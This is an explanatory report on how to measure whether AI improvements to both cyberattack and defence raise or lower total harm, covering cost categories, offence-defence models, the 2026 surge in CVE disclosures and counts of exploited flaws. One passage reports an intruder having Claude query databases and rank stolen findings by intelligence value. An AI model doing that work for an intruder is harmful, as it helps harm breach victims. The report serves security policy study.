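# Measuring whether aggregate harm falls as AI improves both attack and defense

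## What it means for harm to fall when both sides improve

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and the data on them from people who want to steal, spy, extort or disrupt. Until recently, both sides could work only as fast as skilled people could find weaknesses in a system, which attackers used to break in and defenders repaired. AI systems now do a growing part of this work for both sides. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by American experts, covers AI that discovers weaknesses, writes attack code and helps with repair. It describes the possible shift in the balance between attackers and defenders as "both significant and difficult to measure".

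The policy question is whether AI's combined effects on attack and defence raise or lower total damage. Aggregate harm is all the damage that cyberattacks and online fraud do across a population in a given period, including unreported losses. The net effect of AI is the actual harm minus the harm there would have been without the AI capability in question. Nobody observes either directly. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the AI policy institute GovAI, reviewed 27 estimates and settled on a worldwide cost of about $500 billion a year, including defence spending, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Estimates this uncertain would not reveal a change of 10 or 20% from one year to the next. Most evidence on the trend therefore comes from partial measures such as counts of flaws, incident records, surveys and insurance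 claims, each of which covers a different stage in the process that leads to harm.

### From a flaw to a loss

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker could use. For example, the programmer of a tool that companies use to send large files might forget to make it check who is requesting a file before sending it. The flaw exists from the day the vendor ships the code, but it may harm nobody for years.

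If a friendly researcher finds a software flaw before criminals do, the vendor writes a fix (a patch) and discloses the flaw under a public identifier called a CVE. A flaw that a criminal finds first and uses before a fix is available is a zero-day. Even after disclosure, customers remain exposed until they install the patch, and attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw is. Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or fix and its first known use in an attack. A flaw with evidence of use against real targets is an exploited vulnerability. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of these called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, and VulnCheck, a firm that sells security data, keeps a larger one.

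A successful attack produces an incident, an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an organisation's data or systems. If someone gained unauthorised access to data, the incident is also a breach. An incident may lead to losses, such as a ransom, a week without trade, or fraud against customers whose details leaked. But many flaws are assigned a CVE but never exploited, and many incidents cause little loss. A count taken early in the sequence from flaw to loss, such as the record number of flaws disclosed in 2026, can therefore rise while harm falls.

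AI can help either side at almost every step. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe how Google used it to find a bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and fixed the bug before the code reached the public. An attacker with the same tool could have kept the bug secret and exploited it. They also cite 2017 research in which specialists took about three weeks on average to turn a known flaw into working attack code, and AI can shorten that work. Cheaper patching would help defenders a good deal, because patches are expensive. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) reports anecdotal figures of up to a million dollars to develop one patch for critical business software, and over a million dollars in lost working time each time Google's staff had to restart their machines after a patch to the core of the operating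 system. Attackers have also used AI to sort what they steal once inside a network. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which an intruder had its model Claude query databases and rank the findings by intelligence value.

A good deal of harm doesn't involve a software flaw. Phishing, for example, tricks people into giving up a password or a payment. By 2019 badly configured cloud systems may have caused as many breaches as phishing did, according to *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, the follow-up to the 2012 study. Much fraud against individuals relies on data from earlier breaches, so the victim may have no connection to the company that was breached, and may lose money in a later year.

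### Four things that "harm is falling" can mean

Take an invented country where all losses fall on firms, and where the least protected fifth of firms lose more than the others.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Total losses | $100m | $110m |
| Losses per firm | $100 | $88 |
| Total losses if AI had not existed | same as actual | $120m |
| Losses per firm, least protected fifth | $200 | $240 |

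You could truthfully report from these figures that harm rose by 10%, that it fell by 12%, that AI prevented $10 million of harm, or that the weakest firms are a fifth worse off than before. People who argue about whether AI makes the online world safer often have different measures of harm in mind.

The total matters to whoever has to pay, and to a police force or an insurer planning next year's budget. The rate divides that total by the number of firms, people, systems or policies that could have been hit, or by some measure of digital activity such as the value of payments. It shows whether being online has become more dangerous. The total can rise while the rate falls. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* found that payment fraud more than doubled in value between 2012 and 2019 but fell slightly as a proportion of all payments. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019), a talk by one of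 the study's co-authors, gave British figures. Fraud in which the card is not physically present had doubled in number and value, and fraud with lost or stolen cards had tripled in number, while the volume of payments had more than doubled. Clayton took this as a sign that the defenders were winning, but a different denominator, such as the number of adults, would have shown a steep rise.

Neither the total nor the rate isolates AI's part in the change. That requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if the availability of AI had been different, because crime figures also change for other reasons. Clayton's talk gives the example of telecoms fraud, whose estimated worldwide cost fell from $40 billion to $29.2 billion after 2012, in part because phone calls had become cheap and there was less to steal. An analyst who credited the whole fall to better security would have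 been wrong. The counterfactual figure for the invented country, $120 million, is given, but researchers studying a real country have to construct one, usually by comparing groups that differ in their exposure to AI.

There are reasons to expect the worst protected to fare differently from the average. Murphy and Stone write about "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. Such firms have often got away with it because human attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI reduces the effort needed for each additional attack, that neglect stops being safe. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, warns that well-resourced defenders with privileged access to the best models may pull ahead while other organisations, and whole states, fall behind. Lukosiute and colleagues note that the net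 effect across everyone could still be harmful if total defensive capability improves but the gains go to those who were already well defended and the new attacks hit those who were not.

### Why defence spending counts as a cost

Even if losses fall, it matters what it cost to reduce them. Anderson and colleagues set out the categories of cost in 2012, after a report commissioned by the British government put the country's losses at £27 billion a year and was widely disbelieved.

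Anderson and colleagues begin with criminal revenue, the gross receipts of the crime. Direct losses are what the victim suffers, including the stolen money, the hours spent resetting accounts and the trouble an overdrawn account causes. Indirect losses fall on society because the crime exists, whether or not a given attempt succeeds. For instance, banks must keep branches open for people who stop trusting online banking. Defence costs cover prevention, such as spam filters, staff training and law enforcement, and its side effects, such as the annoyance of missing an important message that a filter wrongly marked as spam. Anderson and colleagues define the cost to society as the sum of direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. The sum excludes criminal revenue because the victims' losses already include what the thieves took.

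Spending on defence counts towards total harm because, without the crime, the money and labour would have gone to something else. This spending can far exceed what criminals earn. One network of hijacked computers sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7 million, while spending on spam prevention worldwide probably exceeded a billion dollars. Victims' losses make up a larger share of the cost of older crimes. In Canada in 2003, by figures that Anderson and colleagues quote, crime of all kinds cost victims $47 billion, while the justice system cost $13 billion and defence $10 billion. The 2019 study again found that new kinds of computer crime cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year and payment fraud tens of dollars, while defending against the platforms behind both cost tens of dollars.

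If new AI tools reduce losses by $20 billion but cost $30 billion to buy and run, aggregate harm falls but the total cost to society rises by $10 billion. If AI instead does the work of existing security teams for half the price, society gains even if losses don't change. Anderson and colleagues propose that governments keep increasing spending on collective defence as long as each extra unit reduces direct and indirect losses by at least as much. By that standard, they thought the world spent too much on products such as antivirus software and far too little on catching criminals.

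These costs are hard to add up. Anderson and colleagues refused to give a total because a few very rough guesses would have outweighed the better figures. Lukosiute and colleagues do give one, and about $100 billion of their $500 billion is defence. They took a midpoint of market-research estimates of global security spending, about $200 billion, and assumed that half of it went on prevention. The research firms do not publish their methods. Lukosiute and colleagues also leave out indirect losses, which is a large omission if the older figures are any guide. The 2012 study estimated that in 2010 online card fraud came to $4.2 billion worldwide, and that shoppers and merchants gave up some $30 billion of business for fear of payment fraud.

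### When both sides search harder

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. When it shifts toward defence, harms become "less likely and less severe" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that, in simple models, a technology that strengthens both sides equally still changes the balance.

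Their cyber model concerns zero-days, which can be formidable weapons: the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz used four of them. A system contains n flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, in units such that one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. The expected number is

E[S] = min(n, A) × (n − min(n, D)) / n

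The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed n. The rest is the share the defender has missed. Now let the two sides be equally good, so that each finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. For a single flaw, the chance that the attacker has it and the defender does not is p(1−p), and over all the flaws the attacker alone holds n·p(1−p). With 100 flaws:

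| Chance p that each side finds a flaw | Attacker finds | Both find | Attacker alone holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The attacker's private stock of flaws grows until p reaches 0.5 and then shrinks to zero. At low effort, the two sides search among many flaws and rarely find the same ones, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. At high effort, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so nearly all those the attacker finds are already patched. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It also holds when the defender works twice as hard as the attacker. The attacker's private stock is then half as large for any given level of defensive coverage, but it still peaks when the defender finds half the flaws.

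Nobody knows the true value of p. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers have seldom rediscovered the flaws defenders find, and a 2017 RAND study that gives it inconclusive support. Little overlap would suggest that both sides were then on the low part of the curve, where giving everyone a better search tool increases harm at first.

The model assumes that the two searches are independent, but they may not be if attackers and defenders run similar AI tools. With a correlation r between their discoveries, the attacker's private stock becomes n·p(1−p)(1−r). At r = 0.6, the peak in the table drops from 25 flaws to 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might well find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, but they left the short-run effect of automation open.

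The later, defensive half of the curve also depends on whether the defender can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible for missile attacks on a ship, because the interceptors would start to get in each other's way, so more investment on both sides would favour the attacker. It is unclear whether deception has a ceiling, as software flaws do. They leave phishing and similar attacks to later work, so their result can't be assumed to apply to online fraud.

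Even for software, the model leaves out some important factors. It assumes that a flaw the defender has found is closed everywhere, but better discovery helps defenders only if patches are installed quickly enough. In a UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The model can be extended to include a share u of systems that are still unpatched when the attack comes. The attacker can then use n·p(1 − p(1−u)) flaws on an average system. If half of all systems are unpatched, that number keeps rising until p = 1, where the attacker has 50 usable flaws out of 100.

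The model also leaves out new code. It holds n fixed, but vendors add features every week, and each change can introduce new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defence wins in the long run if defenders can find most flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear. AI makes this harder in one respect, because it helps people write more software. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, expected in 2025 that AI would make the digital ecosystem larger and more complex to defend.

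Access is unequal as well. A single p for "the defender" hides the difference between Google and a dental practice, and Murphy and Stone argue that most companies are very unlike Google. They also think that attackers' labour, rather than a shortage of weak targets, has limited the number of attacks so far. If they are right, AI could raise harm by letting the same gangs attack more victims, even if nobody finds a new flaw.

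So theory does not settle which side AI helps more. CSET found no single answer, and the longer version of its analysis, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), lists forty-four ways AI might affect cyber conflict, some good for attackers and some for defenders. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, concludes that AI favours defence because it is good at detection and struggles with deception. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a policy report, argues that the net advantage will vary from tool to tool and can be measured.

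### What reaches the record

Measurement starts from an identity:

reported incidents = true incidents × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of true incidents that end up in a given dataset. Suppose a country has 1,000 incidents in one year and 40% of them, or 400, reach the official record. The next year, true incidents fall by 10% to 900, but a new disclosure law raises the reporting rate to 50%. The record now contains 450 incidents, 12.5% more than the year before, even though fewer occurred.

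Real reporting rates are lower than in this example, so small changes in the rate affect the counts more. Lukosiute and colleagues collected several estimates: 10 to 12% of American victims in 2016, according to the head of the FBI's complaint centre, around 14% in Britain, and roughly 10 to 18% for businesses. A rise in the rate from 10 to 12% would increase the count by a fifth even if crime stayed the same. AI may itself change the rate. If Maschmeyer is right about detection, firms that adopt AI monitoring will notice break-ins they used to miss, and their incident counts will rise because their defences improved.

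A fall in the number of incidents does not guarantee a fall in financial losses. Lukosiute and colleagues write total damage as a sum over types of crime, multiplying the average cost per incident for each type by the number of potential victims and the share of them who become victims. AI could raise that share through automation, raise the average cost by helping thieves pick out valuable data, or add new types of crime to the sum. Cyber losses are also heavy-tailed, with a few very large events making up most of the total, so a year without such an event can look like progress even if the drop in losses was due to chance.

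Leading indicators, such as how quickly firms install patches, change before harm does. Lagging indicators, such as incidents and losses, measure harm already done, but they are subject to reporting lag, the delay between an event and its appearance in the data. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, which the US government attributes to China, intruders had access to some networks for up to five years before anyone discovered them. Every count of breaches from those years was therefore too low when it came out, and counts for 2026 will be too.

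## Counting software flaws: the record total of 2026

The number of newly disclosed flaws is the quickest partial measure to compile, because the CVE list is public and anyone can count this month's entries. The total for 2026 is more than double that of 2025. This increase is equally consistent with AI making software more dangerous and with AI making it safer.

### How a flaw gets a CVE

Several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can issue CVEs. A CNA is typically the vendor of the affected product or an outside research organisation, according to *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *CVE explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, describes how a flaw gets a CVE. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it to a CNA or to MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the programme. The CNA confirms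 that the flaw is real and meets the criteria, assigns an identifier and publishes a record. Most records also carry a severity score between 0 and 10, where 7 or above is high and 9 or above is critical.

*Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, an analysis by the security data firm Empirical Security, calls this "a deeply human process". People argue over whether a report deserves a CVE, and each CNA has limited time for the reports it receives. The count therefore depends on how many people are searching, how many organisations may issue CVEs and how readily they do so, as Poleg notes beside a dashboard of monthly figures.

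A single new CNA can shift the world total. Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?*, gives the example of Patchstack, which handles flaws in WordPress add-ons. Patchstack became a CNA in June 2021, and that year the number of new flaws in VulnDB, a commercial database, rose from 26,235 to 32,365. The next year the number fell by 591. The team behind the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, became a CNA in February 2024 and was the third-largest issuer of CVEs in 2025. It knowingly assigns CVEs to some bugs that are not security flaws, on the grounds that "any bug could be a security bug". The CVE count for November 2025 was 25% lower than a year earlier. Gooding, in *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs*, attributes the drop to slowdowns at a few large issuers, including Patchstack, which was busy with an internal migration.

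A CVE also doesn't always stand for one flaw. Jericho wrote on behalf of Flashpoint, which sells VulnDB and so has an interest in finding fault with the free list, but the criticisms are specific. CNAs published 48,175 CVEs in 2025, while VulnDB recorded 44,146 vulnerabilities. Some of the CVEs described flaws from earlier years. Others came from researchers who "farm" identifiers, for example by requesting a new one for each re-skinned copy of the same hobby program. The CVE count is about 9% higher than VulnDB's, a difference far too small to explain a doubling.

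### The count for 2026

VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by the afternoon of 13 November. The public tracker CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Both figures appear in Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. Epoch AI's monthly table shows how late in the year most of the rise came:

| | CVEs, 2025 | CVEs, 2026 | Of these, high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
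| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 2,035 |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | 2,926 |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 3,247 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 5,421 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,922 | 7,748 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

January 2026 had about as many CVEs as January 2025, but two-thirds of the CVEs in the first eleven months of 2026 came after the end of June. The growth rate varies somewhat by source. Google's threat researchers found that disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig 2026, *Google*), while Epoch AI's count almost tripled over the same months.

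The 2026 total is much higher than forecasters expected, though still within the range they gave. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, published its forecast for the year on 11 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives the median as 59,427 and the 90% interval as 30,012 to 117,673. According to the press release that DRJ carried, FIRST also thought 70,000 to 100,000 entirely possible. Its median for 2027 was lower, at 51,018. By 5 December, Epoch AI's total for 2026 was 109,348, 84% above that year's median forecast. At November's pace of 574 a day, it will pass the top of the interval before Christmas.

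In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), Jerry Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, fitted a new model to the data up to 30 April and projected 65,632 CVEs for the year. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relays a similar figure and describes the volume as more than 46% above the original forecast. However, Gamblin gives the February forecast as 43,757, well below the median FIRST had announced, and the new projection was only 10% above that median. The new model projected 5,593 CVEs for November, about a third of the actual number.

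Microsoft's figures are the most striking for a single company. It releases most of its fixes together on the second Tuesday of each month. *There's only so much code* (Dontje and Younan, 2026) was written for Cisco Talos, the research unit of Cisco, which sells network equipment and security products. It puts Microsoft's average release before June at 100 vulnerability advisories. September's release had 975 and October's had 1,415, more than a year's worth at the old rate. Even so, Microsoft's increase of about 1,300 accounts for only about an eighth of the rise in the monthly world total between May and October.

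To exclude noisy submissions, Epoch AI (2026) looked separately at 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. Before April 2026, these organisations together had never published more than about 490 high and critical CVEs in a month. They published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI measures from 7 April because that is when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws on its own. The July figure is a little under half of all high and critical CVEs that month, so the rise extends well beyond these organisations.

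### What pushed the count up

Much of the growth in the first months of the year came from changes in how flaws were numbered. GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, issued 785 CVEs between January and April 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026, which accounted for more than half of the growth. Gamblin explains that GitHub had enlarged its team and was assigning CVEs to flaws that previously had only GitHub's own identifiers. VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that no other CNA has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Assigning a CVE to a flaw that has long been public in another database does not change how safe anyone is. Gamblin concluded in May that this was "not a vulnerability explosion". Empirical Security reached a similar view around the middle of the year. It found that only 24 of the 100 most prolific CNAs had measurably sped up over the previous 18 months, and that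 the growth rate of the total had already stepped up in October 2022.

This explanation does not account for the autumn increase. Microsoft has numbered its own flaws for many years, so filling gaps in a catalogue cannot explain the rise from 100 advisories a month to 1,415. New software does not explain it either, since Dontje and Younan say that most of the new finds are in old code, some of it decades old. The increase therefore came from a change in the search for flaws that already existed.

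Willy Tarreau, a developer on the Linux kernel's security list, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the following year that rose to perhaps ten a week, and the additional reports were worthless AI output. Since the start of 2026 the list has received five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and the team has had to bring in more maintainers.

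AI's share of the world total is harder to measure. By July VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, and The Next Web quotes VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity calling such discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". In November Garrity's colleague Josh Bressers said AI was driving "a majority of what we're seeing", although the firm credited Anthropic, the best-known source, with only 442 CVEs, or about 0.5% of the year's total. The two statements can be reconciled because people who find a flaw need not disclose which tools they used, so attributed flaws are a minimum, and because the count nearly doubled again between July and November.

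The timing suggests that AI contributed to the rise, but it doesn't fit perfectly. Poleg notes in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* that the rise at large vendors was already under way in February, two months before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI's partial reply is that Mythos Preview was finding bugs before its announcement, which may have raised the March figures. Epoch AI also warns that some of the spike may reflect greater interest in looking for bugs. If so, AI is still partly responsible, though indirectly, because the publicity drew people in.

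On the standard severity scores, the extra flaws are, if anything, more serious than earlier ones. High and critical CVEs rose from 41% of Epoch AI's total in 2025 to 50% in the first eleven months of 2026, so an influx of trivial bugs can't explain the rise. But a severity score describes how bad an attack through the flaw could be, not whether anyone will attempt one, and the CNA usually assigns it. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google's researchers, who use their own risk rating, rated only 350 of August's 10,740 disclosures as high-risk. That is 3%, much the same share as in January. By VulnCheck's figures, attackers have used about 1.4% of published flaws. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, complained in May that most of the kernel bugs that people find with automated tools and report as security problems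 are ordinary bugs.

Microsoft normally supplies a fix with each advisory, so its 1,415 advisories mean roughly 1,415 fixes were available. But a fix removes risk only once customers install it, and the CVE list doesn't record installation, so the record CVE count isn't enough to tell whether a record amount of risk was removed.

### Old code is finite, new code keeps coming

Dontje and Younan expect the number of flaws found to fall once AI has worked through the backlog of old code and developers also use it to check new code before release. They say AI has found no new type of flaw, but finds familiar types more efficiently. Their precedent is the format string flaw, in which a program treats a user's text as the programmer's own formatting instructions, so the user may be able to read or overwrite the computer's memory. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*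 (Hinton, 2026) reports that this type of flaw became known in 2000, and that discoveries rose until 2005 and then declined.

WeLiveSecurity (2026), the blog of the antivirus maker ESET, also suggests that a peak may be coming. Tarreau suspected in March that people were reporting kernel bugs faster than programmers were writing them, which would mean the kernel was "purging a long backlog". In a reply to Tarreau, the reader rgmoore (2026, *Significant raise of reports*) added the condition that new code must get the same scrutiny before it goes in, and pointed to an attempt to make the review tool Sashiko compulsory for one part of the kernel.

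Format string flaws are a weaker precedent than they seem. They share one recognisable pattern, so simple automatic checks can catch most of them. AI tools look for flaws of every type, and a better model may find some that its predecessor missed in the same code. The number of findable flaws could therefore rise again each time a stronger model comes out, even if nobody writes new code.

Epoch AI's monthly total grew by 26% in August, 22% in September, 14% in October and 1% in November. Critical CVEs peaked at 1,814 in August and were down to 1,439 in November, but 1,493 of November's CVEs still had no severity score, and some of those may be critical. The total may be levelling off because there are fewer flaws left to report or because the CNAs don't have enough staff to keep up.

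Another factor is the amount of new code. *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster*, from KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, argues that there will be more bugs because AI lets people who have never programmed produce software and lets programmers produce more of it. It guesses that the amount of code has more than doubled in a year but says it has no firm metrics. The growth in code matters because, in the long run, the number of flaws found depends on how many new ones are introduced.

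Suppose all software together contains 100,000 findable flaws and programmers add 1,000 a month. Searchers find and fix 1% of the flaws each month, which is also 1,000, so the total stays the same. Now suppose AI raises that monthly share to 5%.

| Months after AI arrives | Finds per month, if programmers still add 1,000 flaws | Finds per month, if AI-written code doubles that to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
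| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 12 | 3,160 | 3,620 |
| 24 | 2,170 | 2,880 |
| 60 | 1,180 | 2,140 |
| Long run | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In both cases, finds jump and then decline, as Talos predicts, but only to the rate at which programmers create new flaws. With the old flow of new code, the count returns to its original level, even though the number of remaining flaws has fallen from 100,000 to 20,000. With twice the flow, the count settles at double its old level, even though only 40,000 flaws remain. We therefore can't infer from the count how many flaws are left.

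This model, like Garfinkel and Dafoe's, assumes that whoever finds a flaw also fixes it everywhere. It also leaves out the possibility that AI-written code is safer or less safe per line than human-written code, which would change the flow of flaws as much as the quantity of code does.

### Estimating how many flaws are left

There is a way to estimate the remaining stock, which biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With software, two teams search the same program independently. Say the first finds 200 flaws, the second finds 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team has found 30 of the first team's 200, or 15%. If it has also found 15% of all the flaws in the program, then its 150 finds are 15% of the total:

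N ≈ 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

Together the teams know of 320 different flaws, so about 680 are still undiscovered. Because the teams have only 30 flaws in common, chance affects the estimate considerably, and a 95% range for the total would run from roughly 700 to 1,300.

The bigger problem is that some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 200 are easy to find and 800 are hard, and each team finds an easy flaw with probability 0.6 and a hard one with probability 0.1. On average, each team finds 120 easy flaws and 80 hard ones, for a total of 200. The teams have 72 easy flaws and 8 hard ones in common, for a total of 80, so the formula gives 200 × 200 / 80 = 500, half the true number. Both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, and this large overlap makes their search look more thorough than it was. Applying the formula separately to easy and hard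 flaws would correct the estimate, since 120 × 120 / 72 = 200 and 80 × 80 / 8 = 800, but in practice nobody knows how hard the undiscovered flaws are to find.

Two teams using the same AI model would also produce this error, because they share blind spots. If the teams divide the program between them, the estimate comes out too high instead, because they rarely have the chance to find the same flaw. Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. Jericho says this is tricky even for experienced analysts when the flaws are in home routers, where one researcher names a function in the code and another names only a parameter.

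Before AI tools became good at finding software flaws, separate searchers found mostly different ones. A 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, which Garfinkel and Dafoe cite, examined some 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of more than 4,300 flaws, largely in browsers and Android phones, and found that two or more people independently discovered 15 to 20% of them within a year. The figures differ at least partly because flaws that stay in a private stockpile are ones that others have so far missed, whereas many people search popular browsers for rewards.

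In 2026 Tarreau said the people who run the kernel's security list were seeing duplicate reports every day, from people using possibly slightly different tools, which had "never happened before". The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as greg k-h (2026), reported duplicates from different groups within the few days it takes to get a fix merged. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "enormous duplication". According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers using AI find the same bugs at once, often on the same day.

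These are impressions from people who receive many reports, and none includes a count, but they suggest far more overlap than in 2017. Torvalds attributes the overlap to people "finding the same things with the same tools". If he is right, we can infer little from the duplicates about how many flaws a different model would find. The overlap could also mean that searchers are running out of flaws to find, which would be good news. The kernel team could help to test these explanations by recording, for each report, which tool found the bug and whether someone had already reported it. If reports from unrelated tools overlapped nearly as much as reports from the same tool, the case for a shrinking stock of flaws would be much stronger.

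Attackers can use the same tools, so when two people report the same flaw, an attacker may have found it too and could exploit it until customers have the fix. One participant in the discussion with Kroah-Hartman argued that people should treat any flaw an AI model finds as already public, and in May a kernel developer proposed making that the rule.

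## Counting the flaws that attackers use, and how fast they use them

Attackers never exploit most of the flaws that receive a CVE, so a count of the flaws they do exploit should track harm more closely. Every such count rose in 2026, but published growth figures range from 10% to "almost 100%", mainly because the counts cover different flaws and end in different months.

### How a flaw gets onto a KEV list

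CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw. The flaw must have a CVE, there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild, and affected organisations must have a clear action to take, such as installing the vendor's update. Exploitation here means running malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Attempts count, even if the target is not vulnerable or is a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attacks. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines does not count, nor does a researcher's demonstration that an attack would work.

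CISA keeps the list to tell administrators what to fix first. US federal agencies must deal with each listed flaw within a set time, which can be as short as three days. According to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, an online copy of the list's dates, agencies had until 7 December 2026 to fix three flaws CISA added on 4 December.

VulnCheck collects evidence from more sources. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows that 79 sources, from WordPress specialists to honeypot operators, were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw in the first half of the year. CISA was first for only 19 of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added. VulnCheck's own honeypots recorded attacks that used 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

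Honeypots also miss some kinds of attack. The Zero Day Clock, a public website that charts exploitation using several KEV lists, found that one large network of internet-facing honeypots had recorded attacks using only a quarter of the flaws on those lists. It had recorded attacks using 45% of the listed flaws in network devices, 2% of those in operating systems and none of those in Apple's products. A KEV list therefore depends on where people look, and it can grow because someone has installed more sensors.

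Both lists count distinct flaws, not attacks or victims. In February 2026 a flaw became public in software from BeyondTrust, a company whose products control access to corporate systems. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days, and five more groups within seven. All of that counts as one entry, however many companies the attackers broke into. A flaw that someone tried once against a honeypot (a decoy system), harming nobody, is also one entry. Continued use of an old flaw adds nothing to the count. In early September honeypots were still recording attempts to exploit a Fortinet firewall flaw with a 2018 CVE number, but those attempts cannot raise the count for 2026.

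### Why the counts for 2026 disagree

Garrity's count of 495 flaws for the first half of 2026 was 10% higher than the number VulnCheck had added in the previous six months. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), a Cisco Talos newsletter, found that CISA's listings up to the end of September were up 37% on the year before. The figure of almost 100% comes from the subheading of Woollacott's article on Google's research, but the numbers in the article show a rise of 71%, from an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August 2026.

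The sources are easier to compare when each one's monthly average for 2026 is set against its average for 2025. The CISA rows use monthly figures from *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a count by the British technology site KBY Technologies.

| Source | Months covered in 2026 | Exploited flaws per month, 2025 | Exploited flaws per month, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January to June | 74 | 83 | +12% |
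| Zero Day Clock (several lists merged) | January to August | 71 | 84 | +19% |
| CISA | January to August | 20 | 25 | +24% |
| CISA | January to 27 November | 20 | 30 | +46% |
| Google | January to August | 10.5 | 18 | +71% |

Much of the disagreement between the two lists comes from the periods they cover. CISA added 172 flaws from January to July 2026, 13% more than in the same months of 2025. From August to 27 November it added 152, compared with 72 the year before. VulnCheck's report ends in June, when CISA's list was only 11% ahead of the previous year, so the two lists agree fairly well about the first half. CISA added flaws a little slowly in the autumn of 2025, which exaggerates the later rise, but its daily pace after July 2026 was also 57% higher than in the first seven months of that year.

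Google's figure probably differs because of what Google counts. The period doesn't explain it, because CISA's list grew by only 24% over the same eight months. Greig describes the total in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) as flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period. There were 141 in eight months, after 127 in the whole of 2025. Such a count leaves out old flaws that attackers start exploiting years later. Those have become rarer, which slows the growth of lists that include them. In VulnCheck's data, 228 flaws were at least two years old when evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025, but only 92 in the first half of 2026.

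In Google's figures, exploited zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 11. If these are part of the larger totals, exploited flaws that already had a fix rose from about 2.5 a month to seven and account for more than half of the total increase. The researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI locate a flaw by comparing a program before and after a patch than to have it discover new flaws.

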